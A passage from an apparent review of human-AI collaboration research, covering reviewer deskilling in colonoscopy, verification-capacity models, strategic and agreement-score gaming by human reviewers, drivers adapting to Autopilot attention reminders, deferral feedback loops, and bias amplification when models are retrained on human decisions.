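Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, half of them wrong, and misses 10% of the errors. A better AI then makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and the reviewer's miss rate quadruples, as in the baggage experiment.

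| | Old AI | New AI, old miss rate assumed | New AI, actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer's detection rate | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 500 | 10 | 40 |

The new AI still lets far fewer errors through. Total harm would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank. That is impossible here, because the error rate fell fifty-fold and a 10% miss rate can grow at most ten-fold. But multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate is a mistake, because it makes the combined system look four times safer than it is.

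The lower detection rate also matters if the AI suddenly gets worse. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of errors from 100 to 500. A reviewer who still catches 60% misses 200, while one who catches 90% misses 50. Reviewers may become more alert after noticing a few of the new errors, but the constant-reliability group in the flight simulation had not fully recovered by the end of the experiment.

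### Colonoscopy without the AI

Evidence of lost skill is harder to obtain, because it requires testing people without the AI after they have used it for a long time. In the best-known study, from Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the system was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after.

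If every procedure were independent, the six-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The true uncertainty is larger because only 19 people performed the procedures. A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group that never used AI. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that an observational comparison like this can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of patients or other conditions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the finding as a "signal", its term for a result that suggests a hypothesis but rests on a single study or a design open to confounding.

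Reduced attention would explain the fall about as well as lost skill. When the endoscopists performed the later unaided procedures, they were also using AI in others, and they may have kept a habit of waiting for it to mark the polyps. In the table's terms, they were doing ordinary work with the AI hidden and did not take the announced test.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

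| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's rise while using AI was statistically significant. Their rate after AI looks higher than at the start, but the share of procedures each of the seven endoscopists performed had also changed. When adjusted for who performed each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were almost the same as before it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This odds ratio isn't adjusted for differences in patients, who were older and more often had symptoms in the last phase.

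For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, just outside that interval. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but they are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since the Polish study counted adenomas, which require a laboratory diagnosis, while the Norwegian study relied on endoscopists' estimates of polyp size by eye.

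Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the decline appears while people are using AI and disappears after its removal. That pattern would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill, which would generally persist. But the experienced Norwegians had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some of them may have ignored it, which would make them a poor test of the effects of dependence. The inexperienced group might have been expected to improve over the 17 months or so between the first and last phases, so their unchanged rate could conceal a loss that cancelled out normal learning. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase.

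AI may even help people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Krakow who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. For sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, the rates were 12.5% and 7.1%. The AI-trained endoscopists also seem to have spent about a minute longer on inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training taught them to look more carefully.

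The difference may just reflect who was in which group, since each group had only three people. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36% and varied as much after training. If trainees were spread evenly over that range, the difference between two random groups of three would have a standard error of about five points, as large as the observed difference. Their confidence interval, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, is much narrower because they treated the 6,000 patients as independent and ignored that six people examined them.

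These three studies do not settle the direction of change. Only the Polish study found a decline, and its design cannot distinguish reduced attention from lost skill. Evidence that skills fade without practice is stronger in aviation. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. They also cite a study in which pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Endoscopists who use AI still handle the instrument and look at the screen all day. A reviewer whose AI takes over the whole task loses far more practice, so colonoscopy provides little evidence about that situation.

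### A model of verification capacity

Gan and Gan ask how much skill an organization would choose to maintain if it understood these effects. They use a mathematical model, and all its figures are simulated. In the model, an organization has to detect errors in its work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Gan and Gan use "verification capacity" to mean the staff's ability to detect errors without the checker. The organization can maintain this ability by paying for training or by leaving some routine work to people as practice. Without either, the staff lose 15% of their skill each period.

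The model adds up the evidence from three sources:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G.

Here d′ is the standard signal detection measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct work. The 0.25 is people's ability without special training, K is their trained skill, and G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If staff wrongly flag 5% of correct work, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

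Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. Raising staff skill from 2 to 3 lets them detect 75 more of every 1,000 errors when they work with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only about one more with a strong checker (G = 16), because they were already missing only four. When no checker is working, they detect 120 more. In the model, the checker is down a fifth of the time, so the extra skill adds on average 84 detected errors per 1,000 with the weak checker and 25 with the strong one. The skill costs both organizations the same, so the one with the strong checker buys less of it.

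The next table shows where this leads after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Staff skill (K) | Detection, checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

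The organization with the strong checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when the checker first fails. People with no special training would detect 12.6%. After the failure, the organization immediately starts rebuilding skill, so the gap between it and the other organizations narrows.

In the model, the organization lets skill decline, but not out of complacency. It foresees the loss and bears all the harm from missed errors, yet is still better off than if it maintained the skill. Over a long history, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, so the better checker is worth having. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of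 errors at the start of an interruption, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

The argument depends on the assumption that a better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker is running. In this model, the assumption always holds if staff are allowed to flag more than about 2.3% of correct work by mistake. Under stricter limits, it can fail when the detection rate is below one half, because extra evidence then has increasing returns. It can also fail for reasons the equation leaves out. If only experts can interpret the checker's output, a better checker could make expertise more valuable. If people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, adding up their evidence overstates what they achieve together.

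Gan and Gan also assumed the rate at which skill disappears, choosing 15% per period for illustration rather than estimating it from data. If unaided skill survives long use of AI, as it may have in Norway, the organization with the strong checker would keep a larger reserve than the table shows. Gan and Gan propose measuring the effect by introducing a checker to different teams in random order and testing each team repeatedly without it.

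Where skill does fade, retraining that begins when the checker fails may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill per period, need a skill of at least 1 to meet the required detection rate, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If their skill is exactly 1 when the checker fails, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 over the next three periods. To stay at 1 or above until the training takes effect, they need to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, which is 37% more skill than the task requires. They can start with less if the organization has already scheduled training that will finish in time or can postpone the work.

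## How people behave when they know they are being modelled

The changes in reliance, attention and skill described so far can happen without anyone intending them. A person who knows, or guesses, that a system is learning about her can also adapt on purpose, to get a better score or to influence what the system learns.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied the self-interested kind of adaptation, under the name strategic classification. The usual example is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. An applicant who knows roughly what the model takes into account might close some credit lines before applying. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction, with a particular distribution map. Each person starts with features x and an outcome y, and once the bank deploys model θ, switches to the features x′ that maximize

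u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x).

Here u is the benefit of showing the model x′, and c is the cost of changing x into x′. In their credit simulation, the benefit is a lower predicted risk of default, and the cost is the squared size of the change divided by 2ε. The best choice is then

x′ = x − εθ

for every feature that people can change, which excludes things like age. If the model puts a weight of 0.5 on the number of open credit lines and ε is 2, each applicant closes one. The cheaper the changes, the larger ε is, and it is also the sensitivity that helps determine whether retraining settles.

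Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The bank's best move is to choose the model with the lowest loss after everyone has responded, which is called the lowest performative risk.

Researchers usually assume that when people change how they look to a model, the outcome y that it predicts stays the same. For example, closing a credit line makes a loan applicant look safer but no more likely to repay. For reviewers, this assumption can be too optimistic, because trying to look reliable can make them less reliable.

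### A reviewer scored on agreement

Suppose a hospital can't check most readings against a biopsy, so it estimates a radiologist's reliability by how often she agrees with the AI. The invented radiologist from the first section disagrees with the AI on 200 of 1,000 scans and catches 110 of its 180 errors.

The hospital now pays a bonus for each percentage point of agreement. If she concedes a share s of the disagreements, her agreement rises by 20s points. Signing readings she doesn't believe bothers her more the more often she does it. Suppose it would take $100 × s² to compensate her for this discomfort. At $5 a point, her net gain in dollars is 100s − 100s², which is highest when she concedes half the disagreements. At $10 a point, it is highest when she concedes all of them. The table assumes she concedes without regard to who is right.

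| | No bonus | $5 a point | $10 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements conceded | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Correct readings | 840 | 830 | 820 |
| AI errors she catches, out of 180 | 110 | 55 | 0 |

The smaller bonus raises her score by ten points and halves the number of AI errors she catches, but barely changes her overall accuracy. If she deferred to the AI first on the scans she was least sure of, that bonus might even improve her accuracy. With the larger bonus, she would still sign off on whatever the AI had decided.

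Agreeing without looking at the scan also saves a reviewer time, so she might do it even without a bonus. In the credit model, by contrast, changing a feature always takes some money or effort.

Scrutiny can make people less willing to follow an AI's recommendations. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the researchers told some participants that a member of the team would review how they used an AI's recommendations. Pay depended only on getting the task right. When the AI's recommendation differed from their first answer, participants in the control group adopted it 79% of the time. Those expecting a review did so 6.9 percentage points less often, and they performed worse because the recommendations they rejected were often right. They presumably didn't want to look dependent on the AI. Whether scrutiny makes people agree more or less therefore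 depends on what they think the observer values, which a developer may not know.

### Training an AI to be fair

People will also give up money to influence what an AI learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in a series of experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

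*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports experiments in which each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The proposer was supposedly an AI in half of the rounds and another participant in the rest. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 of the 213 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did. The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

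In a second experiment with 335 people, the differences from the control group were larger, at about 0.6 standard deviations for people training an AI they would meet and 0.7 for people training one that only others would meet. Personal gain therefore can't be the whole explanation. But participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents. Reviewers with a job or a patient at stake may behave differently.

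Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments, with roughly 200 to 300 people in each, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. To test whether the shift lasted, they had participants come back and play again, this time telling them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved differently, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. If reviewers form habits in the same way, a few weeks of announced data collection could change how they work afterwards.

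It is less clear that participants were trying to teach the AI anything. An article by TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a variant in which nobody would ever meet the trained AI, so its fairness could benefit no one. The results were very similar. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI was to learn how to respond to proposals instead of making them. Participants who would later make proposals to this AI could earn more in both sessions by accepting low offers, which would teach it to do the same. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation, which makes them rather unlike the applicants in strategic classification.

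A radiologist whose labels train a screening AI might recall women with borderline scans because she thinks an AI should be cautious. Her measured accuracy would then probably fall even though she was no less skilled.

### Drivers and attention reminders

Cars with partial automation control their own speed and steering, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to such systems adapted to Tesla's Autopilot over a month. This version of Autopilot inferred the driver's attention from the turning force on the steering wheel. When it detected none for a while, it displayed a reminder, which the driver could end by nudging the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and eventually it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

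*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports that the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases they had at least one hand on the wheel, so the estimate of their attention was crude from the start. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond sooner. But during the alerts, and in the ten seconds before and after them, they looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than they had at first.

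Drivers had most reason to keep warnings from escalating, and escalations became rarer, but the drivers' attention did not improve. A developer who judged attention by how rarely warnings escalated would have concluded that these drivers were becoming more careful, although the count of initial reminders would have suggested the opposite.

The 64% figure is imprecise, because only 72 warnings escalated during the month and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers also coded behaviour only around the alerts, so the study can't show how attention changed during the rest of the driving. A companion trial of a Volvo system, described in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), helps here because it compared assisted with unassisted driving. According to IIHS, all three groups (29 drivers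 in total) did distracting things more often with the automation on. Distraction grew over the month in two groups. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, even though the attention reminders had been updated before it drove.

Some drivers quickly nudged the wheel to silence the alerts and go back to what they were doing. Others may have been responding to an alarm that often went off while they were holding the wheel, rather than trying to cheat.

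### Gaming, improvement and principle

A person can raise her score by becoming more reliable or by gaming it, which raises the score without raising her reliability. Someone who acts on principle does what she thinks is right, or what she thinks the system should learn, and her score may rise or fall.

The same score can come from any of these. Suppose three radiologists start with the record given above, and each one's agreement with the AI rises from 80% to 88%:

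- Anna has studied, and is now right on 80 of the 90 scans that only the AI used to get right. Her correct readings rise to 920, and she still catches 110 of the AI's errors.
- Beth wants the bonus and concedes 80 disagreements at random. She can expect 832 correct readings and 66 caught errors.
- Carla thinks that missing a cancer is far worse than a false alarm. She concedes 80 disagreements in which the AI would recall the woman and she would not.

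Confirmed diagnoses would distinguish Anna from Beth, but no amount of diagnostic data would reveal a motive. If Beth conceded the same scans as Carla, their records would be identical, even though abolishing the bonus would change only Beth's behaviour.

The ultimatum-game experiments suggest that withdrawing the incentive can be a misleading test, because people kept up their new behaviour after the reason for it had gone. A better test is one in which different motives lead to different choices. When the AI was learning to make offers that participants would later receive, rejecting a low offer served both fairness and self-interest. Treiman and colleagues could separate the two only by changing who would meet the AI and what it would learn. Checking reviewers with seeded errors has the same weakness if they learn to recognise those errors, since they can then catch them without getting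 better at finding real ones.

Strategic classification avoids the problem by assuming that y never changes, so all adaptation counts as gaming. That assumption can be wrong even for loans, since an applicant who pays off debts to look safer may really become safer. A developer who makes it about reviewers could dismiss Anna's progress as manipulation.

### Reviewers who never see their estimate

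One objection is that most reviewers never see their own reliability estimate. A radiologist who doesn't know that the hospital counts her agreements can't set out to raise the count. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) provides some support. Participants could choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how the training would use their data. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. But reading was voluntary, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness.

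Keeping an estimate secret limits deliberate adaptation most when the estimate's consequences are also hard to notice. The Tesla drivers saw no attention score, but the car reacted to them every few miles and they could end the reaction within seconds, so they had many chances to learn what the car responded to. A reviewer whose corrections the system accepts or refuses immediately could learn nearly as quickly. A radiologist whose caseload shifts slightly each quarter has much less feedback to learn from.

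People can also react to the belief that they are being modelled when no model exists. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a choice between Box B alone and both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B was said to hold $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Its contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Across two experiments, 41% to 45% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% to 26% when they believed the contents were random. No AI actually made predictions, and participants had no information about the supposed AI's accuracy.

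In a further experiment, 201 people made this choice five times and saw the prediction after each round. The "AI" always predicted one box for some people and always both for the others. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% only because people changed their choices. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The payoffs alone could explain the change, since people in the second group kept finding Box B empty and so had good reason to start taking both. They would have learned this even if nobody had shown them the prediction, just as a reviewer can adapt to an estimate she never sees.

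## Feedback loops through deferral and retraining

When a reviewer's accuracy changes, the data her AI system learns from changes too, and this affects how the system treats her next. In the deferral loop, the reliability estimate determines which cases she gets. Those cases determine how much practice she gets and which of her answers the developer can check, and the next estimate is based on the checked answers. In the retraining loop, she decides cases after seeing the model's advice, the developer keeps her decisions as labels, and the next model is trained to reproduce them.

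### A pilot of 20 cases

Suppose that on one type of case, a reviewer is right 85% of the time and the model 80%. The developer knows the model's accuracy from a large test set but has tested the reviewer on only 20 cases. The system hands her a case if her estimated reliability is at least as high as the model's, so she needs to have gotten at least 16 of the 20 right.

| Right answers in the pilot | Chance | Estimate | Who gets the cases |
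|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 17% | 75% or less | The model |
| 16 | 18% | 80% | The reviewer, on a tie |
| 17 or more | 65% | 85% or more | The reviewer |

In 17% of pilots, the system rates the person below the model and sends her no more cases. The model then makes 20 errors per hundred cases where she would have made 15. Waiting doesn't help, because the developer sees whether she is right only on the cases she receives (selective feedback), so after a year her record still consists of the same 20 cases.

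Selective feedback preserves underestimates of people, but it corrects overestimates. A reviewer who is right on only 75% of cases would pass this pilot 41% of the time. She would then be given cases, and after 400 of them the developer would know her accuracy to within about two percentage points. The mistake would cause about 20 extra errors before it ended.

Updating the estimate after every case can make things worse. Suppose the system recalculates the better reviewer's average each time and permanently stops sending her cases once that average falls below 80%. If she passed the pilot with exactly 16 correct answers, one error in the next four cases ends her caseload. Counting those who fail the pilot, about 45% of reviewers with her accuracy would eventually lose their cases, mostly early on, when the average is based on few answers.

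A pilot of 200 cases would reduce the initial risk from 17% to about 2%. But the deferral rule requires a separate estimate of her reliability on each kind of case. If the 200 cases are split equally among ten kinds, and she is better than the model by the same margin on all of them, there is about an 85% chance that at least one kind will wrongly be assigned to the model.

So far her accuracy has stayed at 85%, so a second pilot would probably have restored her cases. But if lack of practice lowers her accuracy to 75%, the estimate from an unlucky pilot with 15 right answers becomes self-fulfilling, and a larger test would confirm it.

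Giving her the cases back could still be worthwhile. Suppose she would regain her old accuracy steadily over 1,000 cases. She would make about 12 more errors than the model on the first 500, about 12 fewer on the next 500, and five fewer on every hundred after that. The deferral rule never gives her the cases back because it compares the person and the model only on the case at hand.

The lasting error in this example follows from arithmetic and requires only that the system stop observing human performance. The fall to 75%, however, requires people to actually lose skill, and the evidence for that is mixed.

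### Why the surviving errors favour the model

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies the reverse situation, in which the experts are always right and the model's accuracy is unknown. A large language model answers questions and gives a confidence level for each answer. The system must learn how often the model is right at each level, which it can do only by sending questions to the experts. The experts' answers are delayed because questions wait in a queue.

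Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions at some confidence level. There is a 22% chance that it got all of the first three questions experts review at that level right. A system that uses the simple average would then estimate the model's accuracy at 100%, stop deferring, and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower bound instead of the average. The bound is low when there are few reviews, so the system keeps deferring and collecting more of them.

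Underrating the person or overrating the model stops deferral to the person, which cuts off the evidence that would expose the mistake. The opposite errors increase deferral and so produce that evidence. Without deliberate correction, the errors that last are therefore those that give the model too much of the work.

This asymmetry is weaker when the true outcome of every case eventually becomes known. In breast screening, later follow-up shows which women had cancer, regardless of who read their scans, so the developer can keep correcting the model's figures. Follow-up can't correct the radiologist's figures in the same way, because she gave no answer on the scans that the model decided.

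A system that follows people's recent results has the same gap. In the system Mou and colleagues built, the expert's last observed result stays in place while the model decides cases, so an error just before a long break continues to count against the expert. Their experiments don't include loss of practice, because their simulated experts' accuracy follows a preset course no matter how many cases they receive.

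Selective feedback can also distort an estimate while cases are still arriving. If the model decides all the easy cases, the reviewer's record covers only the hard ones, and a developer who takes her accuracy on those as her general reliability has no data to check this against.

### Retraining on advised decisions

Developers often have no better labels than people's decisions. A company that builds a diagnostic model may not know each patient's true condition, so it trains the model to match what doctors concluded. Once the model is in use, doctors see its advice before they reach their conclusions. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyse what happens when the company keeps retraining the model on these conclusions.

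They measure the quality of an answer by how close it comes to the truth, which the company can't see. If u is the average quality of the model's answers, the quality of people's answers after they have seen the model's is

Δ(u) = u + δ,

where δ is the amount that people add or, if it is negative, take away. Sühr and colleagues call Δ the collaborative characteristic function. It resembles the response function from earlier, but its input is the quality of the model instead of an estimate of the person. Strictly, δ can differ between two models of equal quality, because people may react differently to them.

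In the simplest case, each new model learns to copy the latest human answers perfectly. If people advised by a model of quality u give answers of quality Δ(u), the next model has quality Δ(u), the one after that has quality Δ(Δ(u)), and so on. On a graph of Δ(u) against u, the two are equal along the 45-degree line. The next model is better where the curve lies above this line, because people improve on the current model's answers, and worse where the curve lies below it, because people make those answers worse. Stable points are where the curve meets the line.

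Sühr and colleagues prove that quality never declines from one model to the next if the curve never falls below the line, and never improves if the curve never rises above it. In both cases, quality eventually reaches a stable point. The proof assumes that quality has a highest and a lowest possible value and that differences below some minimum size don't count, so quality can move in one direction only a limited number of times. A continuous curve may also cross the line in several places, with stable points of very different quality.

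The formula for indiscriminate reliance from the section on automation bias gives a simple example of such a curve. Suppose doctors working alone are right on 84% of cases, and with the model they switch to its answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right. Their accuracy with the model is then halfway between their accuracy alone and the model's accuracy, and retraining gives the following sequence.

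| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak start | 70% | 77% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 84% |
| Strong start | 95% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 85.4% | 84% |

A company that starts with the weak model gains 14 points by retraining, while one that starts with the strong model loses 11. Both end at the doctors' unaided accuracy. If people can tell good advice from bad, the stable point is higher. If years with the AI reduce the doctors' unaided accuracy to 78%, the stable point also falls to 78%.

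The company can't tell which of these sequences it is in, because it measures each model by how well it matches the doctors' latest answers. Under perfect copying, the match is equally good whether quality is rising or falling. If copying is imperfect and each model is somewhat worse than the answers it learned from, the line to compare the curve with becomes steeper than 45 degrees, so people have to add more to keep quality level.

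### The knapsack study

Sühr and colleagues needed a task whose true answers they knew in order to draw part of a real curve. They chose the knapsack problem, in which each of 18 items has a weight and a value, and the player tries to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, but people find the problem hard. Quality is the value packed as a share of the best possible value. Filling the knapsack at random gives about 60%.

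The study had 1,408 participants. The researchers excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the back button, and analysed the remaining 1,289. Each participant solved ten problems, with three minutes for each. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from about 72% to 92%.

| | Model alone | People with the model's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
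| No model | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People with the weakest model did slightly worse than people working alone, but the difference could be due to chance. They improved on the model's suggestions by about 17.5 points. The improvement shrank as the models got better, and with the strongest model it was half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sühr and colleagues therefore place a stable point at about 92%. If results between the tested models follow a straight line, retraining would reach that point quickly. People using the weakest model would produce answers scoring 89.4%, and people using a model that copied those answers would score about 92%.

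A 20-point improvement in the model raised people's results by only 3.2 points, because they could solve most of the problem themselves. Model quality might matter much more for a radiologist who depends on the AI to point out tumours.

Participants also sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both and they could have submitted the better one. Always choosing the better solution would have raised the curve and the stable point. The potential gain was larger with better models, because people who rejected a good model's suggestion were more likely to submit something worse.

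Bonuses had no detectable effect on quality. Participants earned £2 for reaching an average quality of 70%, and some could earn another 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above that. Average quality was 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with one. The researchers tested the bonuses only on people working without a model, so the conclusion that money wouldn't shift the curve depends on bonuses mattering no more when people have a model's advice.

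The main limitation is that Sühr and colleagues did not retrain any models on participants' answers. To save money and avoid repeated rounds, they trained all six models on optimal solutions. The experiment measured how people respond to models of different quality, and the feedback loop is inferred from those responses. A model trained on people's answers might make the mistakes people tend to make, which they would be less likely to notice. The researchers checked that models trained on participants' answers would cover a similar range of quality, but did not test how people would respond to them.

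The stable point also depends on the measure of quality. When only perfect solutions counted, participants improved on all six models, and the curve did not meet the line within the range tested. People working alone found perfect solutions about 20% of the time.

### Bias that grows between people and AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained an AI on people's answers and then showed its answers to other people. They first had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judge whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. They then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers and had 50 new people work with it.

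| | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First 50 people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| 50 new people, before working with the AI | 49.9% |
| The same people, first block with the AI | 50.7% |
| The same people, sixth and last block | 61.4% |

In each of 300 trials, the new participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. The table counts only the first answers, so the participants had absorbed the AI's tendency from earlier pictures rather than copying its answer to the current one.

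The AI exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Suppose the labels were coin tosses that came up "more sad" 53% of the time. Nothing in a picture would help to predict its label, so the network would match the most labels by answering "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this slight tilt, it did that. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same tilt, its bias stayed at three points. The participants' answers were right 63% of the time, and the network trained on them fell in between, with a bias of 15 points.

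*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines this effect in image classification and language modelling. Models that sample their answers in proportion to the probabilities tend to be better calibrated and more stable under retraining than those that always give the most likely answer. In the coin-toss example, such a model would output "more sad" 53% of the time and pass on the bias without enlarging it, but it would match slightly fewer labels.

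The bias did not grow when people took the AI's place. A second group of people, who learned from the first group's answers, judged 54.8% of the pictures more sad, which was not significantly more than the first group. A third group that saw the second group's answers did not become measurably more biased, and changed its answers in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the AI.

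Part of the difference came from what participants believed about their partner. One further group saw the AI's answers labelled as a person's, and another saw a person's answers labelled as the AI's. Both groups became more biased over time, reaching about 55% in the last block, but less so than people who knowingly worked with the AI.

The sequence stops after one pass, because nobody trained a second AI on the new participants' answers. The snowball effect that Glickman and Sharot describe is therefore plausible but unobserved. Practice can also work against it, since both the first group and the new participants started with a bias that shrank or disappeared with practice before any AI was involved. The researchers did not test how long the bias acquired from the AI lasts, so it is unknown whether it would have disappeared again without the AI.

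*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples, 60 with help from a biased AI and then 25 alone. Participants could acquire the AI's bias and carry it into the unaided part. Warning them about AI errors reduced this effect, although in the third experiment even warned participants made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help. These results show that the bias can persist within a session after the AI's help ends, but they don't show that it lasts for months.

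No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with faces, and the closest results come from other tasks. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants estimated how likely patients were to have dengue or influenza. The dengue estimates they made before seeing the AI's advice rose over successive trials when the AI's errors favoured dengue and fell when the AI was balanced. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that decisions became more stereotypical when recommendations fitted gender stereotypes and less so when recommendations contradicted them. The effect recurred in a repeat with twice as many people per group. Participants in that experiment made their decisions with the recommendations in view, so it is weaker evidence of learning.

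In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) criticizes the field for small samples, little preregistration and flexible analysis, and says he found open data for fewer than a tenth of the papers. Collins doesn't discuss Glickman and Sharot, who chose their sample sizes to have an 80% chance of detecting the main effects and successfully replicated two of their other experiments. Still, the direction of the effect is better supported than its size, which was estimated from 50 people doing an unfamiliar task with no consequences.

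### When the loop helps

The same learning can make people more accurate. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot had people estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates in its direction by about two points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, relative to how much each could have changed their estimates, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

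Such gains can also spread. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared all-human populations with mixed populations of people and machines over several generations of players. The two started out equal, but the mixed populations earned more from the next generation on and were still ahead in the fourth.

For retraining to help, people must correct more of the model's errors than they introduce, and they may not do so even when they see evidence that the model is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although the recoveries they saw did not depend on the classification. The same happened when the treatment worked for nobody. If a developer had retrained the AI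 on these judgements, the new training data would have appeared to confirm its mistake.

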